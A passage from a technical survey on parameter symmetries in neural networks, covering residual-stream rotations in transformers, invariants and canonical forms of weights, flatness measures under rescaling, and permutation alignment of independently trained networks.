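| Matrices and biases that write to the stream (attention output, second feedforward matrix) | W → WQ, b → bQ |
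| Unembedding, which turns the final vector into token scores | W_U → QᵀW_U |

Every vector in the stream is then the old one times Q, and every reading matrix undoes the rotation before any nonlinear function acts.

All layers must use the same Q because each layer adds its output to the stream. If the stream holds xQ and a layer adds zQ′, the sum is a rotated copy of x + z for all x and z only when Q′ = Q. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) reaches the same conclusion and explains that each layer could have its own axes if every skip connection (the path that carries the stream past a layer) had an extra rotation matrix. These matrices would add exactly as many new parameters as new free dimensions.

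SliceGPT uses this symmetry to compress models. It rotates the stream so that its axes align with the principal components of the activations, then deletes the components along which the activations vary least. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of the model's performance on zero-shot tasks, where the prompt contains no worked examples.

### LayerNorm and tied embeddings

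GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), so not every rotation commutes with the normalisation. Van Nierop therefore keeps only the rotations that leave this direction fixed.

SliceGPT instead converts the network into an RMSNorm network that computes the same function. Subtracting the mean is linear (it is multiplication by I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the all-ones column vector), so one can apply it earlier, to the embedding and to every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect. After folding the gains and offsets into the next matrices and biases, one has an RMSNorm network for which any rotation is again a symmetry.

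LayerNorm also creates two more symmetries. Adding a multiple of the all-ones vector to anything a layer writes has no effect, because every later normalisation removes it. Once the LayerNorm gains are folded into the weights, adding the same constant to all of a neuron's incoming weights also has no effect, because the normalised coordinates sum to zero. Anyone comparing raw weights from a LayerNorm model should first remove both offsets by subtracting the means.

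Some models tie their embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn the final vector into token scores. A rotation Q preserves this tie, because if W_U = W_Eᵀ, the new unembedding QᵀW_Eᵀ is the transpose of the new embedding W_E Q. Folding would break the tie, because the gains of the final normalisation would have to go into W_U alone.

Suppose an RMSNorm model keeps its final gains g in place so that its embedding and unembedding matrices stay tied. After a rotation Q, the new gains g′ must satisfy Q diag(g′) Qᵀ = diag(g), provided the embedding matrix has full column rank. If all the gains differ, Q can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, so the model has no continuous rotation symmetry within its own architecture. Storing the unembedding as a separate matrix restores the symmetry without changing the function the model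 computes.

### Counting the free dimensions

The example here is a language model with four layers, a width of 768, six heads of size 128 per layer, rotary encoding and 67 million parameters. The count below was calculated for this report from the formulas above and is not a published figure. It assumes untied embeddings and RMSNorm with the gains folded in.

| Source of freedom | Calculation | Dimensions |
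|---|---|---|
| Value and output matrices | 4 × 6 × 128² | 393,216 |
| Query and key matrices | 4 × 6 × 64 × 2 | 3,072 |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 768 × 767 / 2 | 294,528 |
| Total | | 690,816 |

The total is about 1% of the parameters. Without rotary encoding, the query and key matrices would contribute 393,216 dimensions instead of 3,072, and the share would be 1.6%. Gated feedforward layers would add one dimension per hidden neuron. Multiplying everything written to the stream by a common factor adds one more dimension, but only if we ignore the small constant that implementations add to the normalisation's denominator. Reordering the heads adds no dimensions, but it multiplies the number of equivalent settings by (6!)⁴, about 270 billion.

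One percent is a small amount of compression, but the rotation alone can change every entry of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. A statement such as "this neuron has a large weight from stream coordinate 17" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the axes.

Published counts of redundant dimensions depend on which symmetries they include. Wang and Wang give over 1.1 million for a "Transformer Base" model with 110 million parameters, and they treat the whole model's symmetry group as a product of separate groups for each layer. van Nierop gives 1,473,409 for the smallest GPT-2. That model has 12 layers of 12 heads of size 64, so the attention symmetries account for 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648 dimensions. The remaining 293,761 come from the rotations that fix the all-ones direction. A product of layer groups cannot include these rotations, because they act on all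 layers at once. The rotations also require separate input and output embedding matrices, whereas GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both.

Van Nierop's count of redundant parameters in the largest LLaMA model, 201 million out of 65.2 billion, is too high for another reason. It allows an arbitrary invertible transformation of each head's queries and keys, which rotary encoding rules out. Allowing only one scaled rotation per frequency pair reduces the total to about 118 million, or 0.18% of the model's parameters.

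These lists may be incomplete for a whole model. The attention theorems require two layers to produce the same output for every input, but a layer inside a transformer receives only normalised vectors that the earlier layers can produce. The LayerNorm example shows that this restriction can create additional symmetries. Tran, Bui and colleagues know of no work that characterises all the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

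### Whether trained models respect the rotation

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because an important direction should then be spread over many coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tries to explain why these coordinates stand out. A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the architecture or the training makes special, so that single coordinates may carry meaning.

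They trained a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of width 1,280, then ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had outliers, defined as values above 6 in magnitude.

Because that threshold is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which is large when a few values are extreme and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Drawing each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector gives a uniformly random direction. So if the model's directions were random relative to the axes, the coordinates of a token's vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured values were far higher. Randomly rotating the same vectors brought the kurtosis to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the original axes. However, a kurtosis of 3 in the original vectors would not have ruled out privileged axes.

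LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause because it treats coordinates individually, so the researchers replaced it with an RMSNorm that had a single gain for the whole vector. No operation on the stream then depended on the axes. The model trained equally well, and its extremes were, if anything, more pronounced.

Rounding error was another possible explanation, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the weights of the trained RMSNorm model raised its loss slightly on average, but the change was tiny compared with the loss of about 3.02 and much smaller than the difference between training runs with different random starting weights. This also confirms that the rotation preserves a real model's function in practice.

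Rounding might still matter during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation, so the layers shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. In the other, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, so transformers do not need privileged axes to train well.

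| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's own axes | Kurtosis in the axes the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | the same axes |
| One shared rotation | about 3 | far above 3 |
| Separate rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

The extremes followed the axes in which the layers compute, and they were strong only when all the layers used the same axes. After ruling out other causes, Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, produced the extremes, but they did not claim to have proof. Training a 12-million-parameter language model using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam removes the extremes, which supports their suspicion, at least at a small scale.

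### Why training can favour axes that the function ignores

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent steps in the direction opposite to (3, 1), however the axes are rotated. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it steps opposite to (1, 1). But if the axes are first rotated so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam steps opposite to (3, 1) in the original coordinates. Two networks that compute the same function before an Adam step can therefore compute different functions after it.

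Under the rotation symmetry, every rotated copy of a network behaves identically, but training is not equally likely to reach each copy. Adam favours copies in which some important directions lie along the coordinate axes in which the weights are stored. An outlier coordinate is therefore a real feature of the weights and evidence about how they were trained, even though a rotated copy without it would produce the same outputs.

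*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on Llama-2. It folds the gains into the next matrices and rotates the whole model with a randomised Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size. The outliers disappear and the output stays the same. The aim is to store weights and activations in four bits, where a few large values would force coarse rounding on all the rest. Rounding depends on the axes, so copies that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can perform differently after compression. The attention symmetries also limit the method. It can fold a rotation into the value and output matrices, but it has to rotate queries and keys while the model runs, because rotary encoding prevents that rotation from being folded into their weights.

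More recent work suggests that most of the stream's directions are still arbitrary. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared independently trained transformers, from a two-layer model to Pythia-70m, and found that their residual streams differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. A rotation fitted to one batch of activations could transfer lists of interpretable directions from one model to another without retraining. If training had aligned every important direction with an axis, the models would differ by little more than reordered coordinates and flipped signs. The two findings are compatible if Adam aligns only a minority of directions, as the 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 suggest.

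Whether training favours particular axes of the residual stream may depend on the optimiser. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) shows that several newer optimisers, including Muon, amount to taking steps in a rotated coordinate system derived from the gradient. Rotating the residual stream rotates both the gradient and an idealised Muon step with it, so such an optimiser should not favour the axes in which the weights are stored. In practice, however, Muon usually updates only the hidden layers, while an Adam-style rule trains the embedding and unembedding. Both of these matrices connect directly to the residual stream, so some preference for its axes could remain.

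## Stating a claim so that it survives the symmetries

A claim about weights survives the symmetries if it is true of every network in an equivalence class or false of all of them. An analyst can ensure this by describing only invariants, or by putting the weights into a canonical form first. Some training methods can also help by leaving fewer equivalent settings of the weights.

### Invariants of neurons and attention heads

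In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the product of a neuron's outgoing weight and the length of its incoming weight vector is invariant. These products were 10 and 5 in the two-neuron example. The bias divided by the incoming length is also invariant, and its absolute value is the distance from the origin to the boundary where the neuron switches on.

For an attention head, the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O are invariant because the arbitrary matrices M and N cancel. With rotary encoding, each frequency pair's contribution to W_Q W_Kᵀ is also invariant, so an analyst can report how much of that product comes from slowly rotating pairs.

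The entries of these products still depend on the axes of the residual stream. Rotating the stream by Q turns a product A into QᵀAQ, which has different entries but the same singular values. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, its singular vectors. For example, a head of size 1 in a stream of width 2, with query weights (3, 4) and key weights (1, 0), has a query-key product with one nonzero singular value. This value is the length of the query weights times the length of the key weights, 5 × 1 = 5.

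Singular values measure how strongly a head can respond, but not what it responds to. An analyst needs directions for that, and a claim about directions survives a rotation if it compares two of them in the same stream. For example, it can give the cosine of the angle between the direction one head writes to and the direction a later head reads from. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (Chang and Chang, 2025) recommends describing a transformer's internal vectors only by their norms, pairwise cosines and the angles between subspaces, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

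| Part of the network | Quantity | Unchanged by |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron, one hidden layer | incoming length × outgoing weight | rescaling |
| Attention head | W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O | the head's M and N |
| Attention head | singular values of these products | M, N and rotations of the stream |
| Two directions in the stream | cosine of the angle between them | rotations of the stream |

The table assumes that the normalisation gains are already folded into the weights. Even then, multiplying everything written to the stream by a common factor leaves the function of an RMSNorm model essentially unchanged but scales the singular values of every W_V W_O by the same factor, so only their ratios between heads are meaningful.

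### Path products in deep ReLU networks

The neuron invariant fails in deeper networks because a first-layer neuron's outgoing weights are also incoming weights of second-layer neurons. Rescaling the first-layer neuron therefore changes the lengths of the second-layer neurons' incoming weight vectors.

Products along whole paths avoid this problem. A path starts at an input, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at an output. Every path through a neuron uses exactly one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights, so the two factors of a rescaling cancel in the product. Without biases, the network's output is

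f(x) = Σ over paths (product of weights) × (starting input) × (1 if every neuron on the path is active, otherwise 0).

A bias adds paths that start at the bias instead of at an input. The two-neuron example has four paths, with products 3 × 2 = 6, 4 × 2 = 8, 1 × 5 = 5 and 0 × 5 = 0. At (1, 1) both neurons are active, and the products add up to 19, as before.

The path products do not determine the function on their own. A neuron with incoming weights (−3, −4) and outgoing weight −2 has the same products (6 and 8) as neuron 1, but it contributes 0 at input (1, 1) instead of neuron 1's 14. So the analyst also has to record the signs of the weights, which positive rescaling never changes.

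The number of paths is a bigger problem. A network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 30,100 weights but 100 million paths, so in practice people report sums over paths. Replacing every weight with its square and feeding in a vector of ones gives the sum of the squared path products. In the example, this is 36 + 64 + 25 = 125, which is also 10² + 5². Sums over all paths also survive reordering of the neurons, whereas a single path product does so only if the labels move with the neurons.

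Path products can still differ between networks that compute the same function, because the list of symmetries can be incomplete. For example, changing the outgoing weights of a neuron that never fires can change the path products without changing the function.

### Choosing one representative

A canonical form lets the analyst keep working with weights. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, applies the length-1 rule from the two-neuron example to ReLU networks with biases and several hidden layers. The procedure works from the first hidden layer towards the output. It divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of the incoming weights, then multiplies the outgoing weights by that length. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero keeps its values, because their length is zero and cannot be a divisor. The output layer is multiplied by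 the last set of factors but not normalised, since normalising it would change the function.

Each hidden neuron then has a weight vector of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary where it switches on, and a bias that gives the signed distance from the origin to that boundary. To fix the order of the neurons, the analyst can sort them by their weights, their biases or how often they are active on a dataset.

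A singular value decomposition gives the value and output matrices of an attention head a canonical form. It writes W_V W_O as USVᵀ, where S is a diagonal matrix of singular values and the columns of U and V are the singular vectors. The analyst then keeps only the nonzero singular values and sets the value matrix to U√S and the output matrix to √S Vᵀ. If those singular values are all different, the only remaining freedom is the sign of each pair of singular vectors. Queries and keys can't be treated the same way when the model uses rotary encoding, because doing so would mix frequencies.

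The final layer of a classifier has a simpler rule. The layer computes one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class removes this freedom. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the centred weights have the smallest sum of squares of all the equivalent settings. Centring is also stable, because small changes in the weights change the result only slightly.

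### Where canonical forms jump

Sorting does not have this stability. For example, one neuron in canonical form might have incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and outgoing weight 5.01, and another might have (1, 0) and 5.00. If neurons are sorted from largest to smallest outgoing weight, the first neuron is at the top. Lowering its outgoing weight from 5.01 to 4.99 reverses the order. This changes one weight by only 0.02, but the sorted lists before and after are about 1.26 apart. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, neighbours in the sorted order are on average only a thousandth of the range apart, so even slight further training will reorder many of them.

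Kutomanov finds the same weakness in sorting by weights, biases and activity. A better sorting rule can't remove it entirely. If each neuron is treated as a point whose coordinates are its weights, and there are at least two coordinates, two neurons can trade places along a smooth path without meeting. The network at the end is the original with its neurons renumbered, so the rule must return the original list. But if the rule had no jumps, each place in the list would keep the same neuron along the whole path, and the list would end with the two neurons' weights swapped. Every rule that puts the neurons in order must therefore jump somewhere, even when no two neurons are the same.

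Normalising lengths fails when a neuron's incoming weights are close to zero. If they are (0.001, 0), changing the second weight by 0.001 rotates the normalised vector by 45 degrees. If such a neuron also has a small outgoing weight, it contributes almost nothing, but its canonical weights look as definite as any other neuron's.

Singular vectors are unstable when two singular values are close. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.00) has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Changing both zeros to 0.01 moves the singular values by only about 0.006, to 1.016 and 0.994, but turns the singular vectors by about 32 degrees. If the two values were equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane could serve as the singular vectors. A head with several similar singular values may therefore support a claim about the subspace they share but not about the individual directions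 in it.

An analyst can test for these failures by adding small random changes to the weights, recomputing the canonical form and withdrawing any statement that is no longer true. To compare two networks, it is often better to match their neurons directly than to sort each network separately. Kutomanov does this by matching neurons that are active on similar sets of inputs.

### What weight decay does to the scales

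Ordinary training already removes some of the freedom. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss equal to a constant λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Equivalent networks have the same loss before the penalty is added but can have different penalties, so weight decay favours some of them over others.

Take a ReLU neuron with incoming length p and outgoing length q. Rescaling it by a changes its share of the sum of squares to

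a²p² + q²/a².

This is smallest when a² = q/p. Both lengths then equal √(pq), and the neuron's share is 2pq.

| | Incoming length, outgoing weight | Squares before | Squares after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 5, 2 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 5 | 1 + 25 = 26 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Total | | 55 | 30 |

The function is unchanged, but the outgoing weights are now about 3.16 and 2.24 instead of 2 and 5. Ranking the neurons by raw outgoing weight now gives the correct order, because each weight is the square root of its neuron's invariant.

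Gradient descent moves towards this balance during training. Rescaling doesn't change the loss L, so for incoming weights w and outgoing weights v

w · ∂L/∂w = v · ∂L/∂v.

When the steps are very small, the loss therefore changes ‖w‖² and ‖v‖² at the same rate, and only weight decay changes their difference:

d/dt (‖w‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2λ (‖w‖² − ‖v‖²).

Without weight decay, the difference stays at its starting value. With weight decay of λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, it halves about every 3,500 steps. If the neuron has a bias that also decays, the bias counts as an incoming weight. Adam breaks the cancellation because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, so networks trained with it may be only roughly balanced. The analyst can check this by comparing the two lengths for each neuron.

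In attention, weight decay removes only about half of the freedom in the arbitrary matrix N. Balancing the value and output matrices fixes N's scales and skews but leaves every rotation and reflection possible, because these do not change the sum of squared weights. For a head of size 128, rotations account for 8,128 of N's 16,384 dimensions. The weight decay penalty is also the same for every ordering of the neurons and every rotation of the residual stream.

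### Training for sparse or asymmetric weights

If most of the weights have to be zero, the residual stream can no longer be rotated arbitrarily. Suppose a neuron reads a single coordinate of a residual stream of width 1,000. After a generic rotation of the stream, it reads all 1,000 coordinates. The rotated network computes the same function, but it is no longer sparse. Reordering and rescaling keep zero weights at zero, so "this neuron reads from that channel" remains true as long as the labels move with the neurons and channels.

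Gao and colleagues trained the weight-sparse transformers described earlier by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. The number of nonzero weights fell gradually during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it when every other node was frozen at its average activation. At a similar pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one.

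Small circuits are easier to find from the weights alone. The two neurons and two attention channels in the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. But the researchers still needed about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. At a fixed size, more zero weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not been able to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

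The test by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measures how readable single weights are in such models. They set one weight to zero and measured how much the model's loss rose. Then they restored the weight only at the positions in the text that its description picked out. A description passed if it applied to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight at those positions undid at least 75% of the rise in loss, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. Reordering or rescaling a network doesn't change the test's results, since a rescaled zero is still zero, but rotating it does. A high pass rate is therefore evidence that training has produced useful axes.

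According to the paper's summary, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have one short description that identifies what the weight is for, though the exact share depends on the test. On a single sample of fresh text, 35% and 17% of the nonzero weights passed in the two sparse models, compared with 9% and 5% in the two dense ones. The lower rates given earlier come from a stricter test on ten samples. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models, so the gap between sparse and dense models is better established than any single percentage. Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters and leaves out what it computes.

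Researchers can also build networks that have fewer symmetries from the start. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, tried two designs. One fixes some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values that training cannot change. The fixed positions differ between neurons, so swapping two neurons would put the wrong values in those positions. The fixed values have to be large, typically about 1 when the trained weights are around 0.03. The other design replaces the activation function with one that mixes the neurons through a fixed random matrix. The researchers prove that both designs remove the reordering symmetries, but for the rescaling symmetries they have a proof only for the second.

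They then trained pairs of networks independently and measured how much the test loss at the midpoint between their weights exceeded the average loss of the two networks. For a wide image classifier, the difference was 2.64 with the standard architecture, 1.49 with the special activation function and 0.03 with fixed weights. So with fixed weights, the same position in the list seems to play a similar role in both networks, even without matching neurons first.

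In another experiment, which resembles what an analyst does, a simple neural network had to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights, given as a plain list of numbers. The rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.39 for standard classifiers and 0.86 for those with fixed weights. However, predictors that already ignore the order of neurons also did better on the classifiers with fixed weights, so reordering cannot fully explain the difference.

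Even with the symmetries removed, the trained weights of two networks were often about as far apart as those of two standard networks, and training could take longer. Lim and colleagues did not study in depth whether networks without these symmetries are easier to interpret.

### Flat minima, a claim that did not survive

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss barely changes around it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. By 2017, a popular explanation for why trained networks do well on new data was that training finds flat minima. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling changes the usual measures of flatness without changing the network's performance on new data.

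The smallest example is a single ReLU neuron with output v · ReLU(wx), trained to output 1 on its one training input, x = 1. Near a minimum the loss is ½(vw − 1)². Every positive pair with vw = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. At these minima the trace equals w² + v². It is 2 at w = v = 1 and 100.01 at w = 10, v = 0.1, and it has no upper limit.

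Dinh and colleagues prove that almost any minimum of a ReLU network has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily sharp. In deep networks, rescaling can make the loss steep in many directions at once, so it can still inflate a sharpness measure that ignores a few steep directions. The volume of the region where the loss stays nearly constant doesn't distinguish minima either, because it is infinite for every minimum. Rescaling can carry a small low-loss box around a minimum to infinitely many places that don't overlap.

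They accepted that, among minima found by ordinary training, the flatter ones tend to do better on new data, but they objected to using flatness as the explanation without saying which coordinates it is measured in. They also pointed out that any smooth change of variables can alter the curvature, even one that is not a symmetry.

One way to reply is to change the measure. *ASAM* (2021) introduces adaptive sharpness, which perturbs larger weights by larger amounts. In the example, this multiplies the second derivatives by w² and v², so their sum is 2w²v² = 2 at every scale. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) also combines curvature with the size of the weights in a layer.

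The objection about arbitrary changes of variables needs a more general answer. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), Kristiadi and colleagues (2023) argue that invariance is automatic once the analyst states the metric (the rule for measuring distances between weights) and transforms it along with the weights. This removes the inconsistency, but the analyst still has to justify the choice of metric.

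Restating the original explanation with an invariant measure of sharpness makes it a claim about the function, but the claim can still be false. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several versions of adaptive sharpness on image and language models, most of them transformers. Sharpness correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, but not well with performance on new data. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data unlike the training set. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they correlate with performance.

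More recent theoretical work removes the symmetries before defining flatness, so that flatness is a property of equivalence classes of parameters. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, does this for networks that fit their training data exactly under a squared-error loss. If training with batch size B and learning rate η is stable at such a solution, the flatness measure (where lower means flatter) is at most 2B/η. Low values limit how sharply the output can change near the training inputs, which bounds the error on new data that lie close enough to the training data. In an experiment with ten ReLU neurons and 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied the 2B/η bound. The theory shows that an invariant version of the flatness argument is possible, but it assumes a fixed metric on the equivalence classes, and the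 experiment did not test the bound on error for new data.

The original mistake still occurs. Opazo examined a flatness measure that other researchers had recently used to certify robustness and to penalize sharpness in training. The measure is proportional to the sum of squares of a classifier's final-layer weights, so it changes when one adds the same vector to every class's weights, even though the predictions stay the same. Suppose three classes have the weights 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature. These weights are centred, meaning they average zero, and their sum of squares is 2. A common convention instead sets one reference class to zero by subtracting its weight from all three. The sum of squares is then 5, 2 or 5, depending on the reference class, and the average is 4. Opazo proves that this average is always twice the value for centred weights.

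When used as a training penalty, the measure also pushes equivalent classifiers towards different functions. Opazo confirmed this in 45 paired tests of a single training step, and computing the measure from centred weights removed the discrepancy. Opazo argues that a measure whose value changes while the function stays the same is flawed even if ordinary training never produces weights with a large shared component, which is a separate empirical question.

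Rescaling and shared shifts are only a small part of a transformer's symmetries. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a recent argument that a meaningful measure of sharpness for transformers must also account for the others.

### Can anyone read an invariant?

Invariants can be harder to interpret than the weights they are computed from. In a model of width 768, the query-key product of a head of size 128 has 589,824 entries, three times as many as the query and key matrices combined. A raw weight also links two identifiable parts of the network, whereas a singular value summarises a whole matrix.

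Although the product W_Q W_Kᵀ is large, its rank is at most 128, so it consists of at most 128 pairs of directions, often with a few strong ones. Multiplying it on both sides by the model's token embeddings gives the table W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ. Each entry is the attention score, up to normalisation, from one token to another when both come straight from the embedding. Rotating the residual stream leaves every entry unchanged, because the rotations cancel at both ends. An entry showing that a closing quote attends strongly to an opening quote is easier to understand than any single weight in the head. The table omits whatever earlier layers have added to the stream, and with rotary encoding each distance between tokens needs its own table.

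Weights in a canonical form are both readable and invariant. Equivalent networks share the same canonical form, so every number in it is an invariant. In the two-neuron example, 10 is both an invariant and the outgoing weight of neuron 1 after its incoming vector has been scaled to length 1. However, such a number may jump where the rule that defines the canonical form fails.

Another objection is that the symmetries sometimes carry information the analyst needs. Kiwitt, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2025), in *Symmetries in Weight Space Learning*, study methods that predict a network's properties from its weights. They prove that removing redundant settings can make some prediction problems impossible to solve in full generality, and that whether the redundancy matters depends on the property being predicted.

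Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the raw sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss. For the single ReLU neuron, that limit is 1 at w = v = 1 but about 0.02 at w = 10, v = 0.1. Raw sharpness is therefore the right quantity for predicting how training will behave, and *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses it for that purpose. But it is useless for predicting how the two networks will perform on new data, because they give the same output on every input.

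## Aligning two networks before comparing their weights

Two training runs with the same architecture and data usually end at weights that look unrelated, even when the networks perform equally well. An analyst who has explained one network wants to know whether the explanation also holds for the other. Because the numbering of neurons, the scale and the axes are arbitrary, analysts usually search the second network's equivalence class for the weights closest to the first network's before comparing the two.

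### The loss barrier

The standard test of such an alignment is to average the two networks' weights and see whether the result still works. If L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1, the loss barrier between weight settings θ_A and θ_B is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B) ].

Two networks are linearly mode connected if their barrier is close to zero. Reordering the neurons of one network can change the barrier, because it moves the line between the two networks.

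Suppose two networks each have two inputs, three ReLU neurons, no biases and one output. The training targets are 6 at the input (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1).

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (4, 0), outgoing 1 | (2, 2), outgoing 1 | (0, 3), outgoing −1 |
| Network B | (0, 4), outgoing −1 | (4, 3), outgoing 1 | (2, 0), outgoing 1 |

Both networks fit the data exactly. Halfway between them, the outgoing weights of neurons 1 and 3 average to zero, and the outputs are 3 and 2.5 instead of 6 and −1. With mean squared error as the loss, the barrier is (3² + 3.5²)/2, or about 10.6. Listing B's neurons in reverse order removes the barrier, because the outgoing weights then agree and every network on the line between the two outputs 6 and −1.

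In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order accounts for the barriers between most trained networks. In the formal version that *REPAIR* (2022) gives, a sufficiently wide network trained by stochastic gradient descent belongs, with high probability, to a set whose members have almost no barrier between them after suitable reordering. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supports only the weaker claim that one can find a reordering for each pair of networks. The stronger claim is that a single reordering of each network aligns it with all the others at once, which would give analysts a common numbering of neurons across training runs. As evidence for the stronger claim, the paper reports that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider.

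*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result for networks without activation functions. If the weight matrices are invertible and each hidden layer has at least two neurons, then any two zero-loss solutions can be connected, after reordering neurons, by a zero-loss path that need not be straight.

Some pairs of networks need no alignment. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that models branched from a common early checkpoint can already have a low-loss line between them.

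### Matching neurons layer by layer

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) describes three ways to find the reordering. One of them, weight matching, looks for the order of B's neurons that minimises the squared distance between the two networks' lists of weights. Reordering does not change the Euclidean norm of B's list, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the dot product of the two lists. With one hidden layer, this dot product is a sum of scores, one for each matched pair of neurons. A pair's score is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the product of their outgoing weights. The score for A's first neuron and B's second is 4 × 4 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 17.

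| | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 | B's neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 | −1 | 17 | 9 |
| A's neuron 2 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| A's neuron 3 | 13 | 8 | −1 |

Choosing one entry from each row and column to maximize the total is a linear assignment problem. Taking the largest remaining entry each time gives 17 + 13 + 5 = 35. The best choice leaves out the 17 and totals 9 + 15 + 13 = 37. It pairs A's neurons 1, 2 and 3 with B's 3, 2 and 1, which reduces the squared distance between the networks from 58 to 10. Standard algorithms solve this problem in polynomial time, without trying all n! orders.

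In a deeper network, reordering one layer changes the scores in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard once there are three or more weight matrices, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. They therefore improve one layer at a time. The procedure starts with B's neurons in their original order, visits the hidden layers in random sequence and holds all the other layers fixed. If Aₗ and Bₗ are the weight matrices leading into layer l, and Pₗ is the current reordering of that layer, the table of scores for layer l is

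Aₗ Pₗ₋₁ Bₗᵀ + Aₗ₊₁ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Bₗ₊₁.

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing ones. Solving the assignment problem for this table gives the new Pₗ, and the procedure repeats until no layer changes. The procedure usually takes seconds to a few minutes, but it can stop at a matching that would improve only if several layers changed at once.

Activation matching instead runs both networks on the same data. It scores a pair of neurons by multiplying their activations on each input and adding up the products. Each layer's assignment problem is independent of the others, so it needs solving only once. In the three-neuron example, the activations on the two training inputs equal the incoming weights, and the same matching scores highest, with 34 against 32. The third method uses gradients to search for the reordering with the lowest loss at the midpoint. It gave the lowest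 barriers but needed far more computation.

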